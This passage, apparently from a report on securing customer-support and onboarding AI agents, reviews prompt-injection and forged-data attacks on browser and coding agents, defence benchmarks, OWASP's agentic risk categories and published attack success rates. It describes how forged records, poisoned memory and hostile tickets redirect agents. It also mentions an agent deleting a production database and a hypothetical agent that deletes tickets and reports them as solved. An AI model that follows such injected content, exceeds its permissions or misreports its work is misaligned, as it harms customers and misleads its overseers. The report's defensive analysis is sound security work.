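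Researchers attacked six widely available products. Three can operate a web browser: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. A forged entry in a product review could make them click a button the attacker chose, such as a purchase button, when they were trying to read more reviews. The other three, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are coding agents. They ran an attacker's commands after mistaking a stranger's comment for one from a project's maintainer. They also accepted malicious code because a forged record made it appear that they had already reviewed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

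The browser attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas labels the items on a page with random codes instead of consecutive numbers. An attacker has to write the forgery in advance and can't easily guess the right code.

### How often do the forgeries work?

Choi and colleagues first tested six models on simple questions about records and web pages, such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's false data as its answer. The records were in JSON, a common format that labels each piece of data.

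| Model | Attack success rate, JSON records | Attack success rate, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

When the attacker's forged fields didn't form a complete record, the success rate for JSON fell to between 11.8% and 20.0%. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested, and they may do better.

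The next test used GPT-5.2 as an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Choi and colleagues added 108 forgeries to its 935 existing instruction injections. With no extra defence, 49.1% of the forgeries succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the injected instructions.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the instructions came from a public benchmark and model developers have had time to train against attacks like them, whereas the forgeries were new. The result shows that resistance to familiar injected instructions doesn't carry over to forged data, but a determined attacker might still succeed with instructions.

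### Which defences helped?

| Defence | How it works | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks that each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Adds an unpredictable code to each genuine field name | 28.7% |
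| CaMeL, no policy | A model without tools reads the untrusted text; another chooses the actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and limits its use | 23.1% |
| Progent | Applies rules to each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between pieces of data | 0% |

The input filter flagged 326 of the 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 forgeries, because the forgeries contained no instructions. They were hard for AlignmentCheck to detect because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, so its actions looked appropriate. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the forgeries to a human, but identified the false data as the reason in only one of them.

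The defences with success rates between 22% and 25% are too close to rank, since the difference is three attacks out of 108. Choi and colleagues also found a bug in the normal version of CaMeL that made it lose track of some untrusted data, so a corrected version might do better.

Strict CaMeL stopped every forgery but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Few companies would accept that failure rate in a support agent. Precise rules should be easier to write for a support agent, which usually has fewer tools and a narrower job than the assistants in AgentDojo. Nobody has measured how much of the drop in completed tasks this would recover.

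The agent stayed much more useful with random labels, completing 83.3% of tasks. The labels worked well when an attack depended on forging one particular field. They often failed when the agent had to process a whole list, because the agent included the forged item even though its label was wrong. A fake transaction could therefore still change a total. A company that refunds customers according to their payment history could avoid this problem by using ordinary software to add up the payments in its database.

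In the tests of single models, Choi and colleagues also tried removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted text. This cut the attack success rate on JSON records to 3% or less, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. Customers describing a problem often include web addresses and file names, which need the same punctuation.

Asking a person to approve each action did not reliably help either. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but did not name the button. The coding agents gave reasons based on the forged data, so even a user who read them carefully would have found a sensible argument for approving. Support staff who approve email address changes need to see the result of the identity check in the system that performed it, because the agent's summary may repeat what the attacker claimed.

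## Which OWASP risk categories describe these failures?

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community run by a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its lists of the ten most serious risks in different kinds of software. One list covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), and a newer one covers agents.

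OWASP's list for agents describes the passport and ticket attacks well, though it takes several categories to describe each one. OWASP's much older list for websites describes the Instagram takeovers better, and the agent list has no category for deepfakes.

### How the lists developed

OWASP has maintained its Top 10 for web applications since 2003, according to Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained*. Past versions have included injection flaws and broken authentication, in which a site fails to verify who a visitor is. The first list for LLM applications appeared in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

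The LLM list soon had an entry for agents with too much power, but OWASP's contributors decided that agents needed separate guidance. In February 2025 they released *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a numbered catalogue that designers can use for threat modelling (working out what could go wrong with a system before an attacker does). The shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025).

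Experts wrote the agentic list by consensus. According to an OWASP press release (2025), the work involved more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. A review board that included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated the draft. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) mentions hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments.

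Some contributors to the list work for companies that sell agent security. Keren Katz, who co-led it, works at Tenable, and Michael Bargury, who was on the review board, is chief technology officer of Zenity. Both companies produced demonstrations described above, so they know the attacks first-hand, but they also benefit when customers worry about such attacks.

Two of the categories also appear under other names. *Agentic Security*, a January slide deck (Sotiropoulos, 2026), shows a release candidate in which ASI06 is "Memory & Context Injection", while the final name is Memory and Context Poisoning. Another slide calls ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijack" instead of Agent Goal Hijack, and OWASP's own press release uses nearly the same wording.

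### How OWASP ranked the 2026 LLM list

OWASP released its latest LLM list in August 2026 and, for the first time, checked its experts' opinions against recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes OWASP's document at length, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to classify. The community's vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, weights that Constantin (2026) also reports in *The hardest AI security problems*.

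Prompt injection stayed first, although it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that fewer successful attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to stop injection.

The weights alone don't explain that result. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings. A risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data would score

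0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

A risk that came second in both would score 2.0 and beat prompt injection. Invicti says the vote and the data fully agree on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which holds second place. So OWASP probably either combined scores of some other kind, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote, or relied on its editors' judgment.

OWASP's explanation is plausible, but a low count could have other causes. A database might record an injection attack under its result, such as a data leak. Flaws in a company's own online service, like Meta's, often never get an entry in a vulnerability database. OWASP's explanation could also be used to explain away a low count for any risk that companies spend money on.

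Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. The term covers damaging actions that an application takes because its model produced an unexpected or manipulated output. The usual causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Invicti attributes the rise to agents now being in real use, with damage showing in both the vote and the incident data. Unbounded Consumption (running up a victim's computing costs) rose further, from tenth to sixth, so Invicti is wrong to call Excessive Agency's climb the biggest on the list.

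The reordering changed what the codes mean. LLM06 is Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition but Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, which lists Excessive Agency as LLM03. A code from this list is therefore ambiguous unless it is cited with the year. Eric (2026) found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition on 12 August.

OWASP's LLM list now covers models that serve as components of an application, and its agentic list covers models that act, using tools and memory. An onboarding agent fits both descriptions, so a bank needs both lists.

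### The ten agentic categories

The meanings below draw on Sotiropoulos's slides and the one-line definitions in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The examples are hypothetical.

| Category | Meaning | Onboarding or support example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans | Text in a payslip makes an onboarding agent try to get the applicant approved |
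| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | A support agent looks up a stranger's order and puts it in a reply |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker benefits from authority that the agent inherited or holds | A customer sees records that only the agent's service account may read |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, model or agent is compromised or fake | An altered update to a document-reading tool copies passports to an outsider |
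| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs code that does something unintended | An agent writes a script to open an odd attachment, and the script runs an attacker's command |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or context distorts later decisions | A fake refund rule gets into the support agent's reference material |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other | A forged message tells the account agent that the identity agent has cleared a customer |
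| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems | A false fraud alert leads other agents to freeze thousands of accounts |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something unsafe because they trust the agent | An analyst opens an account because the agent's summary reports that every check passed |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or drifting agent acts outside its purpose | A support agent deletes unsolved tickets to improve its closure rate and reports them as solved |

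### Goal hijack and privilege abuse

Goal hijack (ASI01) is the result of an attack, usually by prompt injection. Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate it with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the email thread, Copilot also reads the instructions. Its task then changes from summarising the thread to sending old emails and attachments out of the company, without anyone having to click on anything.

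The category fits when the agent stops doing what its owner asked, but fits poorly when the agent keeps to its task and works from false information. In the agent data injection attacks that Choi and colleagues studied, for example, forged approvals and senders did not change the agent's goal.

Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) concerns the authority behind an agent's actions. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub access token and passes it to a second agent along with part of a task. An attacker who cannot reach the coding assistant sends a request to the second agent, which uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. The slides call the second agent a confused deputy.

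ASI03 applies to a support agent whose service account can open every customer's record, because that privilege gap exists from the first day, even if no data leaks. Beede's Slack agents, which carried out employees' requests under their own service accounts, also fall under ASI03, even though nobody injected any text.

### Is tool misuse the same as Excessive Agency?

Tool misuse (ASI02) means that an agent does harm with tools it is allowed to use. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as to clear out old items and summarise the result. An attacker's input makes the agent treat current records as old. The agent then deletes those records and emails an outsider the summary, which contains the deleted data, using only calls it has permission to make.

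Sources disagree on how ASI02 differs from Excessive Agency. Fidelis Security presents ASI02 as the agentic form of Excessive Agency. Its example is a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds, because its access token covers more than the task needs. *ASI02 Tool Misuse*, a personal guide published online, separates the two. Under Excessive Agency, the agent has too many tools or permissions, and the remedy is to remove some. Under ASI02, the agent uses the right tools in unintended ways, so the remedy is to limit the arguments and sequences it can use. By that test, the refund bot is a case of Excessive Agency.

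The guide's distinction is more useful because it uses Excessive Agency to describe how a system is built and tool misuse to describe what happens in it. A company can tell them apart by asking whether the attack would still work after removing everything the agent didn't need for its job. TrendAI's encryption experiment was Excessive Agency, because tight table permissions would have prevented it. The Copilot Studio attack was tool misuse, because the agent needed the records it leaked.

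Most real attacks involve both Excessive Agency and tool misuse. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that needs to read a user's mailbox but uses a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The unneeded send function is Excessive Agency, and the forwarding is tool misuse.

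### Poisoned memory and knowledge bases

Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) covers false information in a support agent's context, its saved notes, or the company documents it searches. The context normally lasts for one conversation, but many agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next or use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of company documents and adds relevant passages to the context.

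Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attack on Google's Gemini. The attacker supplies text meant to be saved in the assistant's long-term memory. Gemini retrieves that text in later tasks and still gives wrong answers or acts as the attacker wanted weeks later.

Memory makes an attack last longer and reach more people. A false help article affects every customer whose question brings it up, while a malicious ticket affects the conversations in which the agent reads it. If a hypothetical support agent handled 5,000 conversations a day and 2% were about refunds, a fake refund rule in its knowledge base would reach 100 conversations a day, or 1,000 if staff took ten days to notice. De Ceukelaire's forum comment about a nonexistent discount code was a small, harmless version of this.

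An onboarding agent that keeps notes on finished cases could be open to a slower attack. Suppose a fraudster's application includes a believable claim that a certain consulate has changed its document format, and the agent saves this as something it has learned. Even if that application fails, the agent then checks later forgeries in the "new format" less strictly when they are submitted under other names.

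Such attacks are hard to investigate because the conversation in which the harm occurs may be with an honest customer and contain nothing from the attacker. Staff can trace the cause only if the system records where each stored passage came from and who added it.

The risk is likely to grow. Sotiropoulos notes that companies increasingly adapt agents by changing their memory instead of retraining them. Mistakes that could once enter only during controlled training can now enter while the agent serves customers. He recommends isolating memory, encrypting it and validating information before the agent stores it. Isolation would stop one applicant's claims from affecting another's case. Encryption protects the store from intruders, but not from text the agent saves there itself.

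The category's scope is unclear. Sotiropoulos includes the model's current context, so a forged sender's name would count. Microsoft mentions only stored context in its definition, so Choi and colleagues' forgeries would have no obvious place in the list.

### When people trust the agent too much

Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) covers attacks that reach a person through the agent. In Sotiropoulos's example, a finance assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, but a poisoned memory entry influenced that verification. The finance operator sees a confident statement and approves the fraudulent payment.

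ASI09 covers attacks that exploit a human's trust in an agent, so it doesn't apply when a fraudster talks a support agent into a refund by exploiting the agent's trust in a human.

This category matters because human approval is the usual safeguard against the other risks on the list. In Wirth's CV test and in Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents, the models gave plausible reasons for bad decisions. If a bank relies on an analyst's review to control every other risk, the analyst has to catch such decisions, possibly with only the agent's summary to go on.

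### Least agency

OWASP's general answer to these risks is least agency, the principle that an agent should get only the autonomy its task needs. It extends least privilege, an older rule that a program should get only the permissions it needs. According to the identity company Auth0, least agency also limits how freely an agent can use its access without checking with someone.

According to the security vendor ThreatLocker, OWASP uses "least agency" to mean avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. A refund agent needs permission to issue refunds, so least privilege leaves that permission in place. Least agency also covers whether the agent may refund $2,000 without approval, and whether an agent should make the decision at all. If the courier has marked a parcel as lost, for example, ordinary software can issue the refund.

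By that standard, TrendAI's passport pipeline used an agent where it didn't need one. Sorting text into five or six fields requires a model but no tools. The model could return the fields, and ordinary code could write them to the applicant's record. Injected text could still put nonsense in a field, but the model couldn't open another customer's record.

WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that the agentic list pairs least agency with strong observability, so that staff can see what an agent did and why. The pairing makes sense because a company can't judge how much autonomy a task needs without records of how the agent uses the autonomy it has.

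### Classifying the cases

The table takes the passport, ticket and Instagram cases step by step. Codes that start with LLM come from the 2026 list.

| Case and step | Best category | Another defensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Passport: the agent treats text in the image as a requirement | ASI01 | LLM01 Prompt Injection, which names the method |
| Passport: the agent opens other customers' records | ASI03 | ASI02, because the query tool was legitimate |
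| Passport: the agent writes their details into the attacker's record | ASI02 | LLM10 Improper Output Handling, because no software checked the text |
| Token ticket: the agent follows the ticket's instructions | ASI01 | LLM01 |
| Token ticket: the agent reads the table of secrets | ASI03 | LLM03 Excessive Agency, because triage didn't need that table |
| Token ticket: a "read-only" server allows a write | ASI04 | An ordinary software flaw |
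| Token ticket: the agent posts the secrets in a comment | ASI02 | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Encryption ticket: the agent encrypts the email column | ASI02 | LLM03 |
| Instagram: the system accepts a stranger's email address | Authentication failure, from the web list | ASI03 |
| Instagram: the assistant offers a password reset | Broken access control, from the web list | ASI02 |

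One incident falls under several categories because they describe different parts of an attack. ASI01 covers the agent's goal, ASI03 its authority and ASI02 its actions. The security firm Lakera reads the list as stages of a single breach, in which an attacker corrupts the agent's intent and then exploits its autonomy through its tools and privileges. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a similar chain that ends with people trusting the agent too much.

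Analysts who have to pick one code for the passport case will disagree. TrendAI considers the privilege gap the root cause, which points to ASI03. Someone who thinks the root cause was the model following the instructions in the document would choose ASI01. Both are reasonable, but the first choice assigns the repair to the database team and the second to whoever writes the agent's instructions. A company that keeps statistics should record every code that applies, so that its figures don't depend on which analyst classified the incident.

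The flawed PostgreSQL server is harder to classify. Microsoft defines ASI04 in terms of compromised or tampered components, but this server's flaw was a mistake by its developers. ASI04 could still apply because the category's name refers to vulnerabilities, and the company in TrendAI's scenario did get the flaw from someone else's software. The later flaw in Amazon's server, which could let an attacker run operating system commands, would add ASI05.

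### Does the Instagram case belong on the list?

ASI01 is a poor fit for the Instagram attack because the assistant was still doing the job Meta built it for, though the experts who told Reuters that the attack was prompt injection would presumably choose that category.

ASI03 is closer, since the assistant acted as a confused deputy. But the definitions of ASI03 concern credentials that pass between agents or roles, and no credential reached the wrong party here. The failure was in the step that should have matched the person in the chat to the account.

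OWASP's list of web application risks has covered this kind of failure for years. The 2021 edition ranked Broken Access Control first and included Identification and Authentication Failures. CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, also has an entry for weak password recovery. These older categories describe the case better because they correspond directly to the missing check and the repair Meta promised.

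OWASP's LLM list already contained the right advice before the attack. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* tells developers to put authorization in the systems that carry out an action instead of relying on a model to decide what to allow. However, an agent team that read only the ten ASI categories could have missed the problem, as could a web security team that assumed another team was responsible for the chatbot.

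### Where do deepfakes fit?

None of the ten categories covers a forged passport, a face swap or video injection. In these cases, the agent pursues its intended goal, uses its tools correctly and stays within its privileges, but it approves the wrong person because the evidence is false.

Applying ASI06 to forged documents would make the category too broad to help anyone choose a defence. A forged document does put false information into the agent's context, but so does every lie a customer tells, and each would then count as context poisoning. ASI09 doesn't fit either, because the forgery gets past the software before any person relies on the agent. Misinformation, seventh on the 2026 LLM list, covers false statements that a model produces, not ones it receives.

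OWASP covers deepfakes in a separate guide, so an onboarding agent could be free of all ten ASI risks and still open accounts for applicants whose deepfakes pass its identity checks. *OWASP GenAI Security*, an unofficial index of the project's documents, describes the guide as a playbook for organisations preparing for and responding to deepfake events, so a bank would still need biometric standards, such as CEN/TS 18099 for video injection, to test those checks.

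The gap is reasonable for a list about agents, since forged evidence also defeats identity checks that don't use agents. It becomes a problem when a company treats the list as a complete list of onboarding risks.

### Does the order reflect evidence?

OWASP's launch documents for the agentic list contain no votes, incident counts or weights to support reading the numbers ASI01 to ASI10 as a ranking. Sotiropoulos describes the method as evidence-driven, combining real incidents and exploits with expert views. In the 2026 LLM list, by contrast, incidents counted for a fixed share of the result.

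The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues names a case for six of the ten categories:

- ASI01: EchoLeak
- ASI02: Amazon Q, a coding assistant
- ASI04: an exploit of GitHub's MCP server
- ASI05: code execution in AutoGPT, an early agent
- ASI06: the Gemini memory attack
- ASI10: an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database

It names none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, yet it concludes that the risks "are not theoretical". Beede's findings in working systems make that easy to accept for ASI03. The case for cascading failures (ASI08) is weaker. Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate them with a hypothetical false alarm that spreads through a set of defensive agents, and the explanation of how they happen repeats the one for memory poisoning almost word for word, probably because of a copying error.

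Some of the named cases are also demonstrations by researchers. Fidelis Security notes that there is no evidence of anyone exploiting EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is, so a bank shouldn't use the numbering to justify spending ten times as much on ASI01 as on ASI10. For a support agent that doesn't communicate with other agents, ASI07 hardly matters, while ASI03 may matter most.

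### Criticisms and OWASP's replies

The most specific criticisms of the list come from an anonymous reference page, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*. According to the page, the list describes risks without providing testable controls, an audit procedure or a standard of evidence, and OWASP introduced least agency without explaining how to implement it. The page carries little authority, but its criticisms about testing are easy to confirm because OWASP presents the list as a starting point for people who build and defend agents.

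OWASP has responded to the complaint about implementation mostly by publishing more material. It already had a practical guide to securing agentic applications and FinBot, a system people can practise attacking. In June 2026 it released a maturity framework for agentic security, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcement while an agent is running. Together these partly address the complaint, but a small company has to read several documents to find out what to do.

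Another criticism comes from Jeff Williams, OWASP's founder and now chief technology officer of Contrast Security. *OWASP Founder Jeff Williams* (Smith, 2026) reports his view that the security industry has focused on whether someone can trick the model, when it should be controlling what the model can do. He is criticizing the industry more than OWASP's lists, and the 2026 LLM list similarly advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. However, the list still ranks prompt injection first, so a reader who stops at the top could come away with the priorities that Williams objects to.

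The lack of testable controls makes it easy for vendors to claim coverage. Microsoft's post on the agentic list matches features of its products, including Copilot Studio, to all ten codes except ASI06. For insecure communication between agents, it cites the ability of staff to restrict or disable an agent. That would stop an attack once somebody noticed it, but it wouldn't help the agent detect a forged message. A buyer who sees an ASI code on a product page should ask which attack the vendor tried, on what configuration, and how often it succeeded.

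## How often do attacks succeed, and how much do training and filters help?

In tests published in 2026, attack success rates against one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, ranged from 0% to 91%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions, and differences in those conditions account for nearly all of this range.

Most figures in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The card also gives results for Opus 5, an earlier model. Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public attack competitions, built the benchmark used in two rows. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the score on an earlier version of that benchmark. The office tasks come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor.

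| Test of Claude Opus 5 | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing, with Anthropic's safeguards | Share of tries | 0% |
| Controlling a computer's screen, adaptive attacker | Share of tries | 0.18% |
| Web browsing, no safeguards | Share of tries | 2.09% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, earlier version | At least one success in 15 tries | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, larger version | At least one success in 15 tries | 4.8% |
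| Long office tasks (PromptArmor) | Share of test cases, five tries | 10.0% |
| Coding, older adaptive attacker | Share of tries | 2.68% |
| Coding, newer adaptive attacker | Share of tries | 90.93% |

The two coding rows show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. Both tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool, which learns from how models respond to its attacks. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate was about 34 times as high. A company that had seen only the older result would have greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

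The agent's tools and surroundings also affect how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical screen. Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern on the Gray Swan benchmark. After 15 tries, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases on a graphical screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, which is the closest of the three to a support agent's work. Liu and colleagues found that models follow fewer instructions in images than in text, but their tests did not involve operating a screen.

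An attack also can't succeed if the agent lacks the tool to carry it out. The success rate measured on an agent that can send email is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for an agent without email access.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

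1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real tries are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten tries and over 99% within a hundred.

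The formula overestimates because it applies the average success rate to every scenario, even though the rates differ. Suppose attacks work 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 tries in each scenario the attacker has broken only about 43% of them, because repetition doesn't help where attacks never work.

The formula fits better when successes are very rare. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. From that rate, the formula predicts 0.7% after ten tries and 1.0% after 15, matching the rates Anthropic reports. Rare successes hardly ever occur in the same scenario, so the chance of at least one success grows roughly in proportion to the number of tries.

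The formula can also underestimate the risk of a successful attack. It uses the same success rate for every attempt, but an attacker who sees the agent's replies can use them to improve later attempts.

A company can reduce k by limiting how many tickets one person can send or by slowing down accounts that trigger warnings. That protects the company but doesn't stop an attacker who sends the same message to many companies. If 1,000 support agents each had a 0.1% chance of following the message, the attacker would again have a 63% chance of at least one success.

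### What the newest models score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, summarises the model's performance as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it reports. The summary also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's product announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model less carefully, as more resistant than Opus 5.

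The Fable 5.1 card, from three weeks earlier, describes the test conditions more fully. The Gray Swan benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from competition entries because they worked on several models. They are meant to cause harm such as data theft, data destruction or an unintended payment.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
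| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. The comparison is reasonably fair. Gray Swan ran the tests, and Anthropic left out models that the competitors had attacked directly, since those tend to do worse. The Claude models ran without their defences against injection, while the other developers' public services may have included some. But the card appeared before Gemini 4, so its claim that Claude models are substantially more robust than their rivals doesn't cover Google's current models.

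*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6.2. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 6,900 direct attempts for an even chance of success, but only 24 indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for an onboarding agent that reads documents. A support agent faces both kinds of attack, because the attacker may be the person in the chat.

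OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate and Anthropic's 0.1% come from different attacks, so they don't show which model is safer. PromptArmor tested recent models from all three companies on the same tasks. These were long professional assignments, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with added attacks based on ones its researchers had found. Every model ran at medium effort.

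| Model | Attack success rate (k = 5) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 49.5% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Gemini 4 Carbon did better than Claude Fable 5.2 by more than the margins of error can explain. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance. PromptArmor promotes its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it had a reason to pick attacks that work. Different attacks might change the ranking.

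The larger differences further down the table are harder to dismiss. Across the 21 models PromptArmor originally tested, 34.9% of attacks succeeded. A company that answers a million tickets a year may well choose a cheap model, and should then check that model's results instead of the flagship's.

### Can a customer talk an agent out of its refund policy?

In most of these tests, the attacker hides text in something the agent reads. But a dishonest customer can argue with a support agent directly, and may only want a refund that the policy forbids.

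Researchers often study these attacks with tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an airline and an online shop. The agent has a written policy and tools for changing bookings or orders, and a second model plays an honest customer. In the 2025 paper *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash and colleagues replaced the honest customers with ones who try to get something the policy forbids. Their attack system, made of several cooperating agents, reads the policy before the conversation and plans a story to get around the rules that block its request.

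This worked better than standard jailbreaks, emotional pressure or threats. Simple defences helped, but not enough. The models tested are now old, so the study is useful mainly for its method. It suggests that a company should test its agent with people who have read its refund policy, since real customers can read it too.

In 2025, Zou and colleagues ran a much larger test, a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, trying to make them break their operators' rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Of the 1.8 million attacks submitted, more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. When the researchers reused the strongest attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

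These results are also out of date. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that, on the benchmark that grew out of the competition, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview, and the rate stayed near zero after 100 attempts. The rate for the older Opus 4.6 was about 18% on the first attempt. Old attacks work far less often on newer models, but the same might not be true of new attacks.

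Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up competition that focused on indirect injection. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark on which Fable 5.1 did well was built from entries in Gray Swan's competitions.

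### Telling the agent to be careful

The easiest defence is to add rules to the system prompt, which is often called prompt hardening. The company can tell the agent to treat documents and tickets as information only, and list the actions it must never take at a customer's request.

The one-line rule in the CV test by Mu and colleagues cut the attack success rate against GPT-5 from 91% to 46%, but it helps less when an attacker can retry. If attempts were independent, four attempts at 46% would give the attacker about the same chance of succeeding at least once as one attempt at 91%.

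Such rules are still worth having, but a company shouldn't count them as a barrier against someone who can keep sending tickets.

### Training the model to ignore commands

Developers can also train a model to resist hostile instructions. They place these instructions in simulated emails, web pages and tool results, then reward the model for finishing the user's task and penalise it for obeying the attacker. In adversarial training, they keep searching for attacks that still work and add them to the training data.

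Training probably explains much of the improvement between generations, although published scores rarely separate its effect from that of other changes. On the same Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 tries fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Progress isn't steady, however. Without safeguards, 0.28% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which is from a cheaper line of models, compared with 2.09% against Opus 5 and 2.64% against the newer Fable 5.1.

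This kind of training is harder for support agents because support tickets are supposed to contain requests, whereas a coding agent can usually ignore any command it finds in a web page. A support agent has to act on "please change my delivery address" but refuse an instruction to look up somebody else's order, even when one customer sends both in the same message. If the training makes the agent too suspicious, it will refuse requests from honest customers.

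Training against commands also leaves a gap for attacks that contain none, such as agent data injection.

### Screening text and tool calls

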